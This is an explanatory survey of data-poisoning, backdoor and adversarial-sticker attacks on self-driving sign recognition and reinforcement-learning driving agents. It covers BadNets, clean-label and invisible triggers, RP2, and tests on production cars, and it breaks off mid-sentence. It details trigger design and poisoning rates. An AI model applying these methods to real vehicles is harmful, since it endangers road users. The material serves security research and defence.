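# Poisoning attacks on reinforcement learning agents and the misclassified road sign in autonomous driving

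## How a driving agent learns, and where a road sign enters

A poisoning attack on a reinforcement learning agent tampers with what the agent learns from, so that the trained agent behaves as the attacker wants. Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. The software, called the agent, takes an action, receives a numerical score for the result, and gradually shifts towards actions that score well. Companies use it to train self-driving cars, among other things. An attacker can tamper with the images the agent receives, its scores, the simulator it practises in, or the recorded drives it learns from.

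The usual example of poisoning in autonomous driving is a car that mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign and drives on. The example is slightly awkward for reinforcement learning because researchers first produced that mistake by poisoning an image classifier, which names what is in a picture but makes no driving decisions, and which they trained by supervised learning. How far the result carries over to an agent that learns from rewards depends on how the two kinds of training work and on which part of the car reads the sign.

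### Learning from labels and learning from rewards

Supervised learning starts from examples with the right answer attached. For a sign classifier, each example is a photograph x and a label y, such as "stop" or "speed limit". The classifier f is a neural network, a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers θ, and training sets those numbers so as to make the average error over N examples as small as possible:

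minimise over θ: (1/N) Σ L(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ)

The loss L is large when the network's answer is far from the label. In this training, the network learns about stop signs only from those pairs, which don't show what happens to a car that misses a stop sign. The same method can also train a network to drive. In behaviour cloning, x is the view from the car and y is what a human driver did at that moment, so the network learns to copy the human.

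A reinforcement learning agent learns from rewards, without being given the right answers. *Security of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Demontis, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) describes the process as follows. At time step t the world is in a state sₜ, which includes the positions of the cars and the colour of the traffic light. The agent receives an observation oₜ, which may differ from the state, for instance because a sensor has limits. The agent then takes an action aₜ, such as braking or turning. The state changes, and the agent receives a reward rₜ, which is positive for getting nearer the destination and negative for a collision. The agent chooses its action using a rule called the policy, where π(a | o) is the probability that it takes action a when it observes o.

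One reward is a poor guide by itself, because an action that is free now may turn out expensive a moment later. The agent therefore aims at the return, the sum of rewards from the present step onward, with later rewards counting for less:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

The discount γ is a number between 0 and 1. A discount near 0 makes the agent short-sighted. The Q-value of an action is the return to expect from taking it in a given state and following the policy afterwards:

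Q(s, a) = E[Gₜ | sₜ = s, aₜ = a]

E stands for the average over everything that chance may bring. If the agent acts as well as possible from the next step on, the Q-value splits into the reward now and the best that can follow:

Q(s, a) = E[r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)]

Here s′ is the next state, and the maximum is taken over the actions a′ available in that state. An optimal policy takes the action with the highest Q-value in each state.

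An agent does not know these values at the start. In Q-learning it begins with guesses and corrects them after each step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[Y − Q(s, a)], where Y = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

The learning rate α sets how far one experience moves the estimate towards the target Y. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026), a comparison of driving systems, classes Q-learning as a value-based method. Policy-based methods adjust the policy directly, and actor-critic methods both estimate values and adjust the policy. Deep Q-learning uses a neural network to estimate the Q-values when there are too many states to list. DeepMind made this work on Atari games in 2013, and according to lecture slides from MIT, the main technical step was the replay buffer, a store of past experiences that the agent keeps learning from. An altered reward in the buffer enters Y each time the agent reuses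 that experience.

In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns only from a fixed set of recorded observations, actions and rewards, without acting in the world during training. Demontis and colleagues consider this useful for cars because a half-trained policy never has to drive on a road, but they also note that the agent cannot explore much beyond what the recordings contain. Behaviour cloning also learns from recordings, but it ignores the rewards.

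### The stop sign as a decision problem

A very small example is enough to follow most of the attacks. An agent approaches a junction with one sign and can either brake or continue. The discount is 0.9. At a stop sign, braking costs 1. Continuing costs nothing now but carries a 10% chance of a crash, which costs 100 on the next step. At a speed limit sign, braking costs 1 and continuing costs 0. Nothing after that counts. Costs are negative rewards, so at the stop sign:

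Q(stop, brake) = −1

Q(stop, continue) = 0 + 0.9 × (0.1 × −100) = −9

| True sign | Brake | Continue | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | −1 | −9 | Brake |
| Speed limit | −1 | 0 | Continue |

The optimal policy brakes at the stop sign and continues at the speed limit sign. Its margin is 8 at the stop sign but only 1 at the speed limit sign.

The value −9 is an average over many drives. An agent that runs the stop sign avoids a crash nine times in ten, and the target Y is then 0. One time in ten it crashes, and Y is 0.9 × −100, or −90. The estimate settles near −9 only after enough of both outcomes, and an agent that has not yet crashed has no reason to brake. The result also depends on the discount. With γ below 0.1, the expected penalty for continuing would be less than 1, and driving through would be the better choice under the agent's own scoring. With γ at 0.9, the crash risk would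 have to fall from 10% to about 1.1% before continuing became as good as braking.

The table lists true signs. The agent acts on the sign it observes, but its losses depend on the true sign. An agent that continues at a real stop sign therefore loses 9 on average, whatever sign it observed, even if its Q-values are correct.

### Where the car reads the sign

Demontis and colleagues divide a car's software into perception, planning and control. In a modular system these are separate programs. Perception turns camera images into a list of objects, and its traffic sign recognition component finds and identifies signs. Developers ordinarily train this component by supervised learning on labelled images. The planner receives the list, not the images, and chooses a manoeuvre. It may be a set of hand-written rules or a policy trained with rewards. Control then turns the manoeuvre into signals to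 the steering and brakes.

If sign recognition in such a car misclassifies a stop sign as a speed limit sign, a reinforcement-learned planner will continue, because its policy is responding correctly to a false observation. Demontis and colleagues limit their survey to attacks on the reinforcement learning component and exclude those on perception, so the classic road-sign attack falls outside its scope.

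An end-to-end system has no such border. One network maps sensor data to driving commands, and the sign is a patch of pixels that affects the output. *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026) names imitation learning, of which behaviour cloning is the simplest form, and reinforcement learning as the two most prominent ways to train one. Some of these networks convert the image, a few measurements and a command such as "turn left" directly into an action. Others also learn side tasks such as detecting objects, partly so that people can see what the network has picked up. The first kind never outputs a label such as "stop" that an engineer could compare with the real sign. If developers train such a network with rewards, the rewards shape both how it reads signs and how it drives, so tampering with them could in principle damage both.

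Real systems mix the two designs. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model whose first stage fuses camera, radar and lidar (laser ranging) data into recognisable objects and into embeddings, which are numerical summaries that the network learns. Later stages use both to predict traffic and propose a path. Training signals can flow back through the whole model, as in an end-to-end network, and engineers can still check the explicit objects.

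Driving agents rely mostly on cameras to read signs. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) credits cameras with reading street signs, lidar with geometry and radar with tracking speed. The car also uses a detailed map, so it need not depend on the camera alone for permanent signs. Waymo gives a temporary stop sign as an example of something the car must handle on the spot. A separate validation layer checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws. That layer can stop a car from running a misread stop sign only if it receives information about the sign that doesn't depend on the misreading, and in Waymo's 2025 account the model that proposes the path also generates signals for validating it.

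### What driving companies train with rewards

Waymo is the most explicit about reinforcement learning. Its driving model practises in a simulator and receives rewards or penalties for its actions, while a second model, the Critic, judges the driving. The simulator has to be closed-loop, which means that other traffic reacts to what the car does. In an open-loop replay of a recorded drive, the other cars follow their recorded paths whatever the agent does, so it cannot learn the consequences of its choices. The agent in the stop-sign example also needs a closed loop to learn the consequences of running the sign, because careful drivers seldom do so and their recordings would hardly ever contain the −100 penalty.

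NVIDIA, which supplies models and tools to carmakers, trains its Alpamayo models first by supervised learning and then by reinforcement learning (NVIDIA, 2026). The models take in camera video and produce a path with a written explanation. The reinforcement learning stage rewards sound explanations and agreement between explanation and action, and the company reported gains of 45% in reasoning quality and 37% in consistency for the first Alpamayo model. These rewards concern reasoning more than road safety. A separate tool, AlpaGym, trains models on the consequences of their driving in closed-loop simulation, though as of August 2026 it supported only one model in the family, Alpamayo 1.5. None of the models is meant to run in the car. Developers can instead use them as teachers to train a smaller student model for the vehicle, which would then learn from the rewards only indirectly. The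 newest model, Alpamayo 2 Super, can also output a plain decision such as "stop" or "yield", which NVIDIA suggests passing to the planner of a modular system.

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is an end-to-end system with eight cameras, and the human driver must watch the road throughout. Tesla's *Article 39*, a safety dashboard supporting its request for European approval, describes a network that learns to imitate good human driving. Training also includes a "Reinforcement Learning (RL) stage", which Tesla reports upgrading in April release notes reproduced in Tesla North's *Tesla FSD 14.3 Launches with 2026.2.9.6 Update* (2026). In the August notes, found in Tessie's *Version 2026.21.5* (2026), Tesla repeats that line and attributes a wider understanding of traffic signs to a different change, in the part of the network that processes images. Tesla began giving version 15 to early-access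 users in November 2026 and, according to Nedelea's *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto*, says it spots signs better still. These one-line release notes establish that a reward-based stage exists, but not what it rewards or whether it affects how the system reads signs.

The British company Wayve began with reinforcement learning. Its first demonstration was a system that learned to drive in a day from camera footage and occasional corrections by a safety driver, according to Ingenia's *Wayve is scaling self-driving AI around the world*. Chief executive Alex Kendall recalled in Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0* that in 2018 Wayve trained a policy inside a learned simulator, a network of about 100,000 parameters that predicted a road image of 30 by 3 pixels. How Wayve uses rewards today is less clear. It has advertised a reinforcement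 learning internship to work on its next generation of decision-making systems, which suggests interest but doesn't prove that its current product depends on the method.

### Poisoning, test-time attacks and backdoors

Attacks on any of these systems can happen during training or at test time. Poisoning alters the images, labels, rewards, recorded drives or simulator that a model learns from. A test-time attack alters what the finished model receives, for example by putting a sticker on a sign. Demontis and colleagues make the same distinction, and they count changes to the learning code itself as training-time attacks.

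Attackers also have different goals. Some want to make the model perform badly in general. In the stop-sign example, the poisoned agent might continue at every stop sign, losing 8 more than it should each time. Its developers would probably notice this in the first round of testing.

A backdoor is harder to notice because it is behaviour, planted by poisoning, that stays hidden until a trigger appears. The trigger is a pattern, object or event that the attacker chooses. Suppose the trigger is a yellow note stuck to a stop sign, and the target action, the one the attacker wants, is to continue. The poisoned agent drives past a stop sign with a note, but it brakes at ordinary stop signs and continues at speed limit signs. It therefore receives exactly the same reward as the optimal policy in any test without yellow notes.

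On the street, a yellow note that triggers a backdoor may look much like a sticker used in a test-time attack. An attacker using a sticker has to find a pattern that happens to fool an honestly trained model, while one using a backdoor can choose almost any mark, because the poisoned training gave the mark its effect. However, the backdoor attacker needs access to both the training and the road.

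Three measurements recur in the experiments. The poisoning rate is the share of training samples or time steps that the attacker alters. Clean performance is how well the poisoned model does its intended task when no trigger is present. It is measured by accuracy for a classifier and usually by average return for an agent. The attack success rate is the share of attacked cases in which the model does what the attacker wants. It counts misread pictures for a sign classifier and can count wrong actions for a driving agent, so the same percentage may mean quite different levels of danger.

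## Poisoning the data that teaches a car to read signs

The misread stop sign comes from an experiment at New York University. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a network to read stop signs as speed limit signs when they had a small sticker on them, and to read signs normally otherwise. They used no reinforcement learning, and the network labeled signs rather than choosing actions.

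### The BadNets experiment

The attacker in this experiment is a service that trains networks for other people. The customer chooses the network's design, supplies the training images and gets back the trained parameters θ. Before accepting them, the customer measures accuracy on validation images that the attacker never sees. The attacker can add images, change labels, alter the training settings or set values of θ by hand, but cannot change the network's design. An outsider who adds a few images to a public dataset has far less access, although the attack on signs worked mainly through altered images and labels.

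Gu and colleagues used Faster R-CNN, a detector that first finds the signs in a whole street scene and then classifies them. They trained it on 8,612 US traffic images in which each sign had a box around it and a label. They sorted the signs into stop, speed limit and warning signs.

Their first trigger was a yellow square, about the size of a Post-it note, at the bottom of the sign. They copied images of stop signs and pasted the square onto each copy, using the sign's bounding box to find the sign and scale the square. They could not match the angle of the sign, because the data did not record it. Then they changed the label on each copy from "stop" to "speed limit", added the copies to the training set and trained the network as usual. They repeated the procedure with two other triggers, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower.

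| Trigger used in training | Stop signs with trigger read as speed limit | Average clean accuracy | Clean accuracy on speed limit signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (honest network) | – | 90.0% | 88.3% |
| Yellow square | 90.3% | 89.3% | 82.9% |
| Bomb | 94.2% | 87.1% | 76.3% |
| Flower | 93.7% | 90.2% | 84.7% |

With the yellow square, average clean accuracy fell by only 0.7 points. But all three poisoned networks became worse at reading ordinary speed limit signs, and the bomb network lost 12 points on them. A customer might have become suspicious after comparing accuracy on each type of sign with that of an unpoisoned network, but probably not after checking only that average accuracy met a single target.

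The researchers also stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network labelled it a speed limit sign with 95% confidence. That number is the network's score for one photograph, not a success rate over many real signs.

In a variation, Gu and colleagues gave the altered images random wrong labels. The network trained on them classified only 1.3% of signs with the yellow square correctly. A network trained on unpoisoned data classified 82.0% of the same kind of images correctly, so the square caused some errors by covering part of the sign, but the poisoning caused nearly all of them.

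### Why validation misses the backdoor

During training, the network reduces the sum of two errors:

total error = Σ L(f(x; θ), y) over clean images + Σ L(f(x′; θ), "speed limit") over altered images

Here x′ is a stop sign with the yellow square. Both sums can be small at the same time because the network can use the square to determine which label to predict. The validation images contain no yellow squares, so validation measures only the first sum. More clean images would make that measurement more precise but would provide no information about the second sum.

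Cruder poisoning is easier to notice than a backdoor. Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, compared random wrong labels with a backdoor on pictures of handwritten digits. Giving 20% of the training images random wrong labels reduced one simple classifier's clean accuracy from 90.1% to 83.0%. A backdoor in the same share of images reduced it only to 89.8%, with an attack success rate of 98.8%. Random wrong labels can also go unnoticed, though, since another type of classifier lost less than a point of accuracy.

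Gu and colleagues then examined the network they had trained with random wrong labels. They looked at its last convolutional layer, the final stage that extracts visual features before the network decides on a label. Three groups of neurons (small units that each output a number) in that layer became active only when the yellow square was present, while the others behaved the same with or without it. The network had therefore learned the trigger as a largely separate feature, which helps explain how it could still read ordinary signs. Defenders can search for such a feature, and some methods of removing backdoors rely on this.

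### Retraining on Swedish signs

Developers often download a finished network and retrain part of it for a new task. Gu and colleagues tested whether the backdoor would survive this retraining. They kept the feature-extracting layers of the poisoned US network, replaced the layers that assign a label, and trained those new layers on clean images of Swedish signs in five categories.

The retrained network read 74.9% of clean Swedish signs correctly, slightly more than the 72.7% for a network retrained from an unpoisoned US one. With the trigger present, its accuracy fell to 61.6%, compared with 70.2% for the unpoisoned version. Retraining had kept the neurons that responded to the yellow square, but the new layers had not learned to connect them with a speed limit. The attacker could therefore make the Swedish network misread signs more often, but could no longer choose what it mistook them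 for.

The attacker could strengthen the effect by multiplying the weights that feed those neurons by 20 before releasing the US network. Accuracy with the trigger then dropped to 45.1%, 25 points below the network without a backdoor. Accuracy on clean images also dropped, to 68.3%, which made the stronger backdoor easier to notice.

### Correct labels and invisible triggers

Anyone who looks through the BadNets training data can find a stop sign labelled "speed limit". A clean-label attack avoids such mislabelled images by altering only images that already belong to the target class. To make the model read a stop sign as a speed limit sign, the attacker adds a faint pattern to pictures of real speed limit signs and leaves their labels alone. After the model is trained, the attacker adds the same pattern to a stop sign.

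Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019), in *A New Backdoor Attack in CNNs by Training Set Corruption*, tried this on 16 types of German sign. Their pattern was a set of faint vertical stripes:

v(i, j) = Δ sin(2πjf/m)

Here j is the pixel's column, m is the number of columns, f is the number of waves across the image and Δ is the pattern's strength. They used six waves and added the pattern to 20% of the images in the target class, about 200 of the 16,000 training images.

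The attack succeeded in 26% to 93% of cases, depending on the target sign and the strength of the stripes at test time. Those figures are averages over the seven types of sign that were easiest to attack, so they overstate the attack's general success. Correct labels make the attacker's task harder because the network can learn a speed limit sign from its actual appearance and ignore the stripes. In BadNets, only the yellow square could explain why some stop signs had the wrong label.

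Clean-label attacks have since become much easier to carry out on other images. In *Checkerboard*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) altered 20 of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and their attack succeeded 95.7% of the time. Their trigger is a faint checkerboard that they derived from a formula, without training a network or looking at the data. They did not test it on road signs.

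Other attackers change the labels but hide the trigger. Li, Xue and colleagues (2019), in *Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks via Steganography and Regularization*, wrote the word "Apple" 100 times into the lowest bits of an image's pixel values. Changing the lowest bit might turn a brightness of 142 into 143, a difference a person cannot see. Their network read 92.6% of stop signs with the hidden text as speed limit signs and kept an accuracy of 96.8% on clean images. When they changed the same kind of labels but hid no text, the success rate was 0%, so the network had learned the hidden text. However, they had to alter 22% of the images in the source class to reach a 95% success rate on signs.

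Both sign experiments added their patterns to digital images. A roadside attacker could not expect a change of one brightness level, painted on a metal sign, to survive the camera. Fluorescent ink is more practical. *FIGhost* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses it to draw a red heart that stays invisible until someone shines ultraviolet light on the sign. The attacker can switch this trigger on for one car and off for the next, but needs full control of the network's training and access to the sign beforehand.

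### How much data the attacker needs

Gu and colleagues do not give a poisoning rate for their traffic signs, but more recent measurements put it very low for classifiers. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) looks for the lowest rate that gives about 90% success on the German signs. An attack using a 3-by-3-pixel patch and changed labels needed only 0.1%, or about 39 of 39,209 training images. Its success rate was 97.9%, and clean accuracy was 95.1%, against 95.3% for unpoisoned networks. An attack that slightly warps the image needed 5%. A clean-label attack reached a success rate of 86.6% at a poisoning rate of 3.8%.

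In the same experiments, an attempt to make only seven types of sign respond to the patch also changed how the network classified 98.8% of the other signs carrying it. Adding correctly labelled pictures of those other signs with the patch on them reduced this to 6.5%. An attacker who wants a note to affect stop signs but not warning signs therefore has to train the network on correctly labelled warning signs with the note, as well as mislabelled stop signs with the note.

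Detectors are harder to poison because they can report two signs in the same place. A classifier that answers "speed limit" has necessarily stopped answering "stop", but a detector may output both. Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026), in *BadDet+*, counted the two outputs separately. They poisoned four detectors with a blue square as the trigger and tested them on digitally altered images and on photographs of real signs with the trigger attached. These are their results for poisoned data alone, averaged over fixed trigger positions:

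| Detector | False sign reported, digital | True sign still reported, digital | False sign reported, photographs | True sign still reported, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 95.7% | 85.7% | 94.1% | 99.0% |
| FCOS | 93.3% | 34.5% | 79.8% | 81.2% |
| DINO | 94.1% | 5.8% | 79.8% | 22.2% |
| YOLOv5 | 96.6% | 3.1% | 82.1% | 21.8% |

Faster R-CNN still detected the true sign in nearly every photograph, even though the attack's success rate was high by the usual measure. A cautious planner that received both "stop" and "speed limit" could brake. Gu and colleagues used the same type of detector and did not count how often it also labeled their poisoned stop signs as stop signs, so their 90.3% may include signs that the network also labeled correctly.

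Dunnett and colleagues conclude that poisoned data alone works only on DINO and YOLOv5, and only when more than half the training images are poisoned. *CIS-BA* (2025) finds that success against an older YOLO detector levels off at a far lower poisoning rate, just above 0.9%, but its trigger is a person holding an umbrella overhead and it does not concern road signs. The very low poisoning rates reported for sign classifiers are therefore a poor guide to how much data an attacker would need to poison to fool a detector in a car.

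An attacker who also controls the training code can do better. Dunnett and colleagues added a penalty for every confident report of the true sign when the trigger is present:

penalty = −log[1 − σ(z − τ)]

Here z is the network's score for the true sign, τ is a threshold, and σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The penalty rises steeply once z passes τ. With this penalty, Faster R-CNN reported the true sign in only 4.1% of digital images and 26.8% of photographs. The same penalty can also make a sign disappear from the detector's output, which worked against Faster R-CNN on 94.9% of digital images and 62.0% of photographs.

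### Noise that prevents learning

Some poisoning aims to ruin sign recognition in general. Hapuarachchi, Dang and Xiong (2025), in *Securing Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Vehicles*, added faint noise to the training images, left every label correct and used no trigger. They chose the noise δ to make training as easy as possible:

minimise over θ and δ: L(f(X + δ; θ), Y), with no pixel changed by more than ε

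They gave each type of sign its own noise pattern, so the network could get the training labels right by recognising the noise, and it learned little about the signs. On clean German signs, its accuracy fell from 99.90% to 10.6% at the strongest setting (ε = 16 out of 255 brightness levels). At 4 levels, where people can barely see the noise, accuracy was 52.1%.

Unlike BadNets, this attack is immediately visible in an ordinary validation test. It also requires poisoning nearly all the training images. When just 5% of them were left clean, accuracy stayed above 90%, presumably because the network could no longer get every label right from the noise alone.

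Their defence applies nonlinear transformations to the training images, converting them to greyscale, changing their brightness and hue, or inverting their colours. This disrupts the noise but leaves the signs recognisable, and it raised accuracy at the strongest setting from 10.6% to 96.05%. The procedure keeps adding transformed images until the network reaches a target accuracy on clean ones, so the defender needs some trustworthy labelled images. A defender with enough of them could also add them to the training set, since a small share of clean images defeated most of the attack.

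### From a wrong label to a wrong action

Gu and colleagues suggested that a misread stop sign could send a car through a junction, but they did not test this on a car. If the planner from the earlier stop-sign example trusted the label completely, it would continue at 90.3% of stop signs bearing the yellow square. Its average loss would be 8.2 instead of 1, assuming the network read the remaining signs correctly.

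A real car takes many pictures as it approaches a sign. If each picture had an independent 90.3% chance of being misread, the car would read at least one of ten pictures correctly about 64% of the time. But the errors are unlikely to be independent, because every picture shows the same note on the same sign. The success rate for single images is therefore not enough to determine how often the car would stop.

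The fluorescent-ink attack comes closer to targeting a vehicle's actions. Yuan and colleagues also attacked vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words. They asked what a sign was and what the vehicle should do, then rewrote the training answers to name the wrong sign and give matching advice, such as "stop immediately". The models still learned from prepared answers, not from the consequences of following that advice.

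## Altering the sign itself: stickers, posters and tests on production cars

People often confuse poisoning with a test-time attack on the sign itself. The best-known attack of the second kind appeared in 2017, the same year as BadNets, and both made a classifier classify a stop sign as a speed limit sign, which probably explains much of the confusion.

### Robust Physical Perturbations

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, tried to fool a sign classifier with stickers that passers-by would take for graffiti. Most earlier attacks changed the pixels of a digital image. Such attacks tend to fail on a real road because the camera's distance and angle keep changing, a printer can't reproduce every colour, and an attacker can alter the sign but not its background.

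Their method, Robust Physical Perturbations (RP2), looks for a single pattern δ that works in many photographs at once:

minimise over δ: λ‖M·δ‖ + NPS + E[J(f(x + T(M·δ); θ), y*)]

The attacker changes the sign and leaves the network's parameters θ fixed. The loss J is small when the network outputs y*, the wrong label the attacker wants. E is the average over photographs x of the sign. Some are real photographs taken from different distances and angles and in different light, and others are images the researchers cropped, brightened or distorted. T moves and turns the pattern to match the sign in each photograph. The mask M is 1 where a sticker may go and 0 everywhere else, and λ sets the weight of the penalty for a large pattern.

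NPS is the non-printability score, which penalises colours that the printer cannot produce:

NPS = Σ Π |p̂ − p|

The sum runs over the colours p̂ in the pattern, and the product over all printable colours p. If a colour in the pattern matches a printable one, one factor is zero, so that colour adds nothing to the score.

Eykholt and colleagues chose where to put the stickers by first letting the pattern cover the whole sign, with a penalty that favoured changing few pixels. The changes gathered where the classifier was weakest. The researchers then restricted the pattern to those areas and recomputed it. This method requires the network's parameters, which an attacker would not normally have, although Eykholt and colleagues argued that an attacker could approximate them by reverse-engineering a car's software.

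The researchers tested the patterns on two classifiers of their own, one trained on US signs and one on German signs with US stop signs swapped in. For the still photographs, they used 15 combinations of distance and angle, from 5 to 40 feet away and up to 60 degrees to the side. For the drive-by tests, they mounted a smartphone on a car, started filming about 250 feet from the sign, drove towards it at up to 20 mph and classified every tenth frame.

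| Alteration to the stop sign | Classifier and target label | Success, still photographs | Success, drive-by frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed poster of the whole sign | US, Speed Limit 45 | 100% | 100% |
| Graffiti-like stickers | US, Speed Limit 45 | 66.7% | – |
| Abstract-art stickers | US, Speed Limit 45 | 100% | 84.8% |
| Abstract-art stickers | German, Speed Limit 80 | 80% | 87.5% |

Some of these attacks succeeded by a narrow margin. At 5 feet and 45 degrees, the US classifier gave the sign with abstract-art stickers a score of 37% for Speed Limit 45 and 31% for stop. The researchers also cropped every image by hand so that the sign was where the method required it. With roughly random crops, the abstract-art stickers produced the target label 70% of the time on the US classifier and 60% on the German one.

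In the experiment, the network only labelled cropped frames from the phone's video, and no car drove itself. But ITPro's *McAfee researchers trick Tesla autopilot with a strip of tape* later described the stickers as setting an automated car in motion.

The method still works on newer networks at close range. In *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), researchers stuck two printed bars on a real Speed Limit 35 sign, covering about 19% of its surface. They photographed it from four distances, the farthest under 5 metres, and four current classifiers identified it correctly in 6 of 16 cases. Versions trained with the paper's defence were correct in 12 of 16.

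### The first tests on real cars

Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, attacked a commercial system without access to its parameters. They chose speed limit signs because most commercial systems at the time could recognise only those. They altered the signs to fool their own networks, hoping the changes would also fool the car's network, an effect known as transfer.

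The team expected fewer than 5% of the signs to transfer, so they tested about 1,500 on a television before printing any. They photographed the screen from 7 to 15 metres away at angles of up to 45 degrees, and a separate network classified the photographs. About 100 signs fooled that network in more than 90% of the views, and the team chose the final set from these by hand.

Morgulis and colleagues put the printed signs around a test track in the Negev desert and drove past them for several laps at 30 to 70 km/h. About 40% of the signs fooled the car, and those signs did so on almost every lap. The signs had already passed a demanding selection, so the 40% is weak evidence of how often an altered sign would work without that selection. The team also counted a success when the sign recognition froze for about a minute, which they had not expected, and a failure when the car ignored a sign.

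In a test published in 2020, researchers at the security company McAfee put a strip of electrical tape across the middle of the "3" on a 35 mph sign. A Tesla read the limit as 85 mph and its cruise control accelerated, according to Claims Journal's *Electrical Tape on Sign Tricked a Tesla Into Speeding in a Test* (2020). The driver slowed the car safely, and McAfee said the problem was not a serious risk to motorists. MIT Technology Review's *Hackers can trick a Tesla into accelerating by 50 miles per hour* (2020) reported that the affected cars used a Mobileye EyeQ3 camera system, and ITPro reported that the tape did not work on newer versions of the Model S and Model X. McAfee had begun with stickers on stop signs but, according to Autocar Pro, switched to speed limit signs because cars did not yet brake for stop signs.

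### Four production models

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested several published attacks on four cars for *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, a paper for the 2025 NDSS security conference. They borrowed or rented the cars, which were 2023 and 2024 models from top-selling brands in the US. Under an agreement with the manufacturers, they name five candidates (Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson) but do not reveal which four they used or which results belong to which car.

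They tested hiding attacks, in which stickers are meant to stop the system from reporting a sign. They used three published methods, including a version of RP2 for detectors, and computed a pattern with each method against each of two public detectors, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN. That gave six patterns for each type of sign. One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed limit signs and one recognised both, so there were five pairings of car and sign. With six patterns for each pairing, there were 30 combinations.

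The researchers ran the tests on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons. They drove towards each sign at 5 mph, three times per combination. An attack succeeded if the dashboard did not show the sign when the driver needed it.

| Method | Transfer success in the original paper | Successful combinations on production cars |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| Seeing isn't Believing | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
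| Fooling the Eyes | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |
| All three | 51.6% on average | 2 of 30 (6.67%) |

The two successful patterns both defeated stop-sign recognition in the car that could read both types of sign, and they worked in all three runs. The low average success rate across all four cars therefore understates the risk to that model's owners. None of the six patterns hid a speed limit sign from the same car. Wang and colleagues reported the stop-sign weakness to the car's manufacturer. They needed a little over two hours to run all their tests on each car, so an attacker with access to that model could find a working pattern in an afternoon.

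Fooling the Eyes, the method with the best published record, never worked in the tests on production cars. Wang and colleagues had to rebuild all three methods because the original researchers had not released their code, but a poor copy is unlikely to explain the failure. Their version of Fooling the Eyes reached 98.7% in the original setting, against a published 98.8%. The drop from 51.6% to 6.67% somewhat exaggerates the difference, because the older papers generally counted individual video frames, while Wang and colleagues counted whole approaches to a sign.

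They estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign recognition systems sold in the US in 2023. That figure includes every car sold by all five candidate brands, but they tested only one model from each of four, so it would be safer to treat it as an upper limit.

### How cars remember signs

Wang and colleagues suspected that part of the gap came from the way cars store signs. They parked each car, held up a sign for one or three seconds, took it away, waited up to a minute, and then drove past the place where it had been. Three of the four cars still responded to the missing sign in every trial, and discarded it only after passing that spot. Ordinary object tracking, which follows an object from frame to frame, typically keeps a lost object for less than three seconds.

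This spatial memory makes it harder to hide a sign. Suppose a car has ten separate chances to detect a stop sign, and the attack hides the sign with probability 0.9 each time. One detection is enough for the car to remember it, so the attacker has to succeed all ten times:

P(sign stays hidden) = 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

Faking a sign needs only one success. Even if the car mistakes a poster for a sign only 10% of the time at each moment, the attacker will probably succeed at some point:

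P(fake sign appears) = 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

Both results assume that the ten detections are independent, which is as unlikely here as it was for the yellow note. If all ten always had the same outcome, the probabilities would return to 0.9 for hiding and 0.1 for faking. When a real car approaches the sign, the probabilities fall between these two cases and also depend on how the pattern performs at each distance.

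To allow for distance, Wang and colleagues divide the approach into n stretches and measure the share of frames fᵢ in which the attack hides the sign in each one:

hiding success = Π fᵢ^(m/n), where m = d/(vt)

A car has m = d/(vt) chances to store a sign, where d is the distance at which it can first detect the sign, v is its speed and t is the time it needs to store a detection. Wang and colleagues measured RP2 against a detector whose parameters the attacker knew. The attack hid a stop sign in 100% of frames at 25 to 30 metres but only 10% at 5 to 10 metres, with an average of 56.8% over the whole approach. At 30 mph, a car that needs one second to store a sign has about 2.2 chances over those 30 metres, and their formula for the attack's success rate gives about 15%. If the car needs half a second, the rate falls to about 2%. The average over several speeds and storage times was 6.6%.

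Memory can also reverse the ranking of attacks. In *Seeing isn't Believing*, the hiding pattern was about three times as successful as the fake sign when success was counted by frames. With memory included, the fake sign succeeded 87.6% of the time and the hiding pattern 45.1%. Fake signs can also be projected, as in Cyber@BGU's *Signs from above*, where a drone projected a speed limit sign onto a building. A Mobileye 630 system, which informs the driver but does not control the car, then raised the limit it reported from 30 to 90 km/h.

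However, memory cannot explain all the failed attacks on production cars. The one car without it resisted all six stop-sign patterns, and the only car that an attack fooled had it. The cars' detectors may differ too much from the public detectors that Wang and colleagues used to compute the patterns.

### Turning a stop sign into a speed limit sign

To turn a stop sign into a speed limit sign, the attacker has to hide one sign and fake another in the same place. Faking is the easier part. If the car has a 90% chance of misreading the sign at each of ten independent moments, it will almost certainly record a speed limit at least once. But in 65% of approaches it will also record a stop sign at least once. Wang and colleagues point out that the outcome then depends on whether a later reading replaces an earlier one, and they leave the question to future work. These are the results for three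 possible designs:

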